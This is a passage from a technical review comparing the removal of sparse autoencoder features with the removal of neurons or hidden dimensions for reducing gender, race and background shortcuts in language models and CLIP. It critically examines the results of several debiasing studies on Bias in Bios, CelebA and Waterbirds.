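Removing features worked clearly better than removing neurons. In Gemma, removing the neurons even increased the classifier's reliance on gender. Marks and colleagues attribute this to the neurons most responsible for gender also helping to recognise the profession.

But these "neurons" are single axes of the residual stream and of the layers' outputs, not feed-forward neurons after their nonlinearity. A wide spread is least surprising across axes of this kind. A random direction in Pythia's 512 hidden dimensions would have a participation ratio of about 171, so removing 55 dimensions across the whole model could easily leave most of the gender signal intact. The experiment shows that removing a few dozen hidden dimensions is not enough, but it doesn't show how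 many would be, or whether removing the same number of feed-forward neurons would work better.

Removing features also lowered accuracy on the groups the Gemma classifier had handled well. The four groups are equally large, so their accuracies in the table can be averaged directly. Before, the classifier was right on about 99.6% of the male professors and female nurses, and on 36% of the female professors and male nurses. Zeroing the 43 features chosen by a person changed these figures to about 78% and 75%, so the features had contributed to correct answers as well as mistakes.

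Marks and colleagues repaired most of the damage by retraining the classifier on the original skewed biographies with the features still set to zero. Profession accuracy rose to 93.1% in Pythia and 95.0% in Gemma, and worst-group accuracy rose to 89.0% and 92.9%, close to the results of training on balanced data. The gender score stayed near 52%, although gender still predicted every training label. The remaining gender signal was apparently a less useful cue than the profession itself.

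### Is the task too easy?

Gender in these biographies depends heavily on a few words, so removing it may not require an autoencoder that captures anything more abstract. When critics of the experiment zeroed only ten features in Pythia's embedding layer, profession accuracy reached 85.6% and worst-group accuracy 72.3%, nearly as high as with all 55 features. They also deleted pronouns and titles from the training texts and trained a new classifier on an early layer, without an autoencoder. Its profession accuracy was 93.7% and its worst-group accuracy 89.2%, about the same as SHIFT with retraining.

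The method's developers accept that word deletion works equally well here, and that their method may have worked only because it amounted to word deletion. They think the evidence that their method would work on harder tasks is very weak. They still think the experiment shows that zeroing the features removed enough information to stop the classifier from relearning the shortcut. They add that word deletion requires knowing the shortcut in advance, whereas reading the features could reveal one nobody had noticed.

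The criticism also changes what the number of features means. Ten features can be enough at the embedding layer because later layers compute gender from the words those features represent. The small number therefore shows that gender enters the network through a few features, not that later layers store it compactly. Zeroing only the other 45 features, all after the embedding layer, gave a worst-group accuracy of 58.5%, well below 72.3% but above the 41.5% from removing 55 hidden dimensions. The features' advantage therefore does not come entirely from single words.

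### Which features reduce which bias?

Experiments by Shan and Mueller on Gemma-2-9B suggest that the choice of ranking still matters a great deal for sparse features. If these features separated attributes cleanly, the choice would matter less than it does for neurons. For each of the two rankings described earlier, by integrated gradients and by correlation with a demographic label, Shan and Mueller zeroed the top 100 features per layer, or up to 4,200 features across the model's 42 layers.

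Their bias score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers about professions and a reference distribution, which is an equal split for gender and race and comes from US labour statistics for education. To check legitimate knowledge, they also measured how accurately the model matched names to demographic groups.

| Features zeroed | Change in bias about professions | Change in accuracy on names |
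|---|---|---|
| Gender, ranked by integrated gradients on names | −6.1% | +0.8% |
| Race, ranked by integrated gradients on names | −34.2% | −2.1% |
| Race, ranked by correlation on professions | little improvement | −14.5% |
| Education, ranked by integrated gradients | +75.5% | – |
| Education, ranked by correlation | −30.7% | – |

The increase for education came from what Shan and Mueller call prior collapse. With the features set to zero, the model answered "Bachelor's degree" for professions whose requirements differ, such as teachers and counsellors. The removed features had apparently also carried legitimate information that helped the model distinguish professions.

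The results for race were also uneven. Zeroing the features brought the answers for engineers and developers closer to an equal split but moved those for janitors and carpenters further from one. Zeroing only the features that both rankings selected could increase race bias by over 95%.

Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotypes and demographic recognition rely on independent mechanisms, but they also describe race bias as deeply entangled with recognition. Their gender result is consistent with independence, though a 6.1% reduction leaves most of the bias in place. Their race result shows that the right ranking can partly separate bias from recognition. Veloso and Schütze found much more overlap between the neurons for stereotyped and factual gender, but they used different models and prompts, so we can't attribute the difference to the change of axes alone.

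Many of the features with the highest attribution scores responded to formal or technical language instead of demographic words. A stereotype can therefore depend on features that no one would label "race" or "gender", so counting features with demographic labels would miss them.

### Hair colour and backgrounds in CLIP

For images, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, ran a similar comparison using a version of CLIP with 768 hidden dimensions and autoencoders with 49,152 features. They used CelebA with the usual roles reversed, so the model had to recognise gender, and hair colour was the spurious attribute. In one layer at a time, they zeroed every feature whose average activation was higher by some threshold when the spurious attribute was present. They did the same with hidden dimensions.

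One version of the test used the threshold that worked best for both overall and worst-group accuracy. A relaxed version put more weight on worst-group accuracy and allowed accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to 4%. The table gives the highest worst-group accuracy in any layer.

| Dataset and version | Nothing removed | Hidden dimensions | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, standard | 77.8% | 78.9% (layer 0) | 81.1% (layers 7 and 8) |
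| CelebA, relaxed | 77.8% | 80.6% (layer 1) | 86.7% (layer 9) |
| Waterbirds, standard | 22.4% | 22.4% (every layer) | 24.6% (layer 2) |
| Waterbirds, relaxed | 22.4% | 22.4% (every layer) | 36.6% (layer 5) |

Removing features did better in every row, but the gains from the standard version are small. The CelebA percentages are consistent with a worst group of 180 images, so the rise to 81.1% would be six more images classified correctly. On Waterbirds, the standard version changed nothing in seven of the 12 layers. Even the best result from the relaxed version leaves nearly two thirds of the worst group misclassified.

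The comparison also favours the features, because Joseph and colleagues reported the best of up to five autoencoders per layer on CelebA and up to three on Waterbirds, while the hidden dimensions had one attempt. The choice of autoencoder matters. In layer 1 of the relaxed Waterbirds test, the three autoencoders gave 22.4%, 30.8% and 19.2%. The figures for hidden dimensions on Waterbirds are identical in all 12 layers, which suggests that the search removed few or none of them. If so, the search failed to find useful dimensions to remove, and its result is weak evidence about what removing a larger set would do.

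Joseph and colleagues suggest that backgrounds are easiest to separate in early layers, before the network mixes them with other features, and that local attributes such as blond hair are easier to separate later. The best layers fit this idea, but two datasets are too few to establish it.

They report a feature count for a different shortcut, words written on an image, which can make CLIP label a dog as a tiger. Their defence zeroed 495 features in the last layer. It raised accuracy on three sets of such images from 66% to 72%, 63% to 67% and 54% to 79%, and lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. The 495 features are only about 1% of the total, but their directions could span well over half the dimensions of a 768-dimensional space.

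### An artefact of the axes, or real entanglement?

These results could mean that spread is an artefact of using single neurons as axes, or that attributes stay entangled on any axes researchers have tried. Both can be true, because spread depends on where an attribute lies relative to the axes, and entanglement on where it lies relative to other attributes.

Rotating the axes changes a direction's weights on them but not its angle to another direction. Suppose the background and the bird type each have a direction, with a cosine similarity of c. Erasing the background direction leaves √(1 − c²) of the bird signal's length, which is 95% if c is 0.3 and 60% if c is 0.8. A rotation can reduce the number of axes that encode the background from 768 to 1, but erasing the background would still leave the same share of the bird signal.

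A sparse autoencoder does more than rotate the axes, so it could also reduce entanglement, but Fereidouni and colleagues found that it does so only partly. In Gemma-2-2B, the overlap between the four parts of speech was about 38% for hidden dimensions and about 18% for the features of a 16,000-feature autoencoder. Zeroing whole features was more selective than zeroing hidden dimensions in only 19 of 40 comparisons. A method that weakened features or dimensions only at activations typical of the concept did better on features in 38 of 40.

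*SEM*, a study of bias in CLIP, measures the remaining entanglement. Its captions, such as "a photo of a female doctor", combine each gender with each of 100 professions. One probe is trained to predict the profession, and a second is trained to predict the gender from the first probe's 100 profession scores alone. In one version of CLIP, the second probe was right 92% of the time when the first used CLIP's own dimensions and 80% when it used sparse features. For seven racial groups, the figures were 96% and 76%. Chance would be 50% for gender and 14% for race, so sparse features reduced the entanglement but left much of it.

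*SEM* also applies one of its editing methods both to sparse features and to CLIP's own dimensions. On Waterbirds, editing sparse features gave lower worst-group accuracy than editing CLIP's dimensions in a smaller CLIP model (49.8% against 56.3%), but higher accuracy in a larger one (52.3% against 40.0%). On CelebA, editing sparse features did better in both models. Editing sparse features therefore often works better, but not always.

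The artefact explanation is convincing for hidden dimensions, because rotating the residual stream can change the count without changing what the model does. It is weaker for channels and feed-forward neurons, because the nonlinearity fixes their axes. An experiment could separate the two explanations by comparing the removal of feed-forward neurons with the removal of sparse features for the same spurious attribute. It would need to use the same ranking method and match both the number of units removed and the size of the disturbance. None of the comparisons on Bias in Bios, CelebA or Waterbirds does this.
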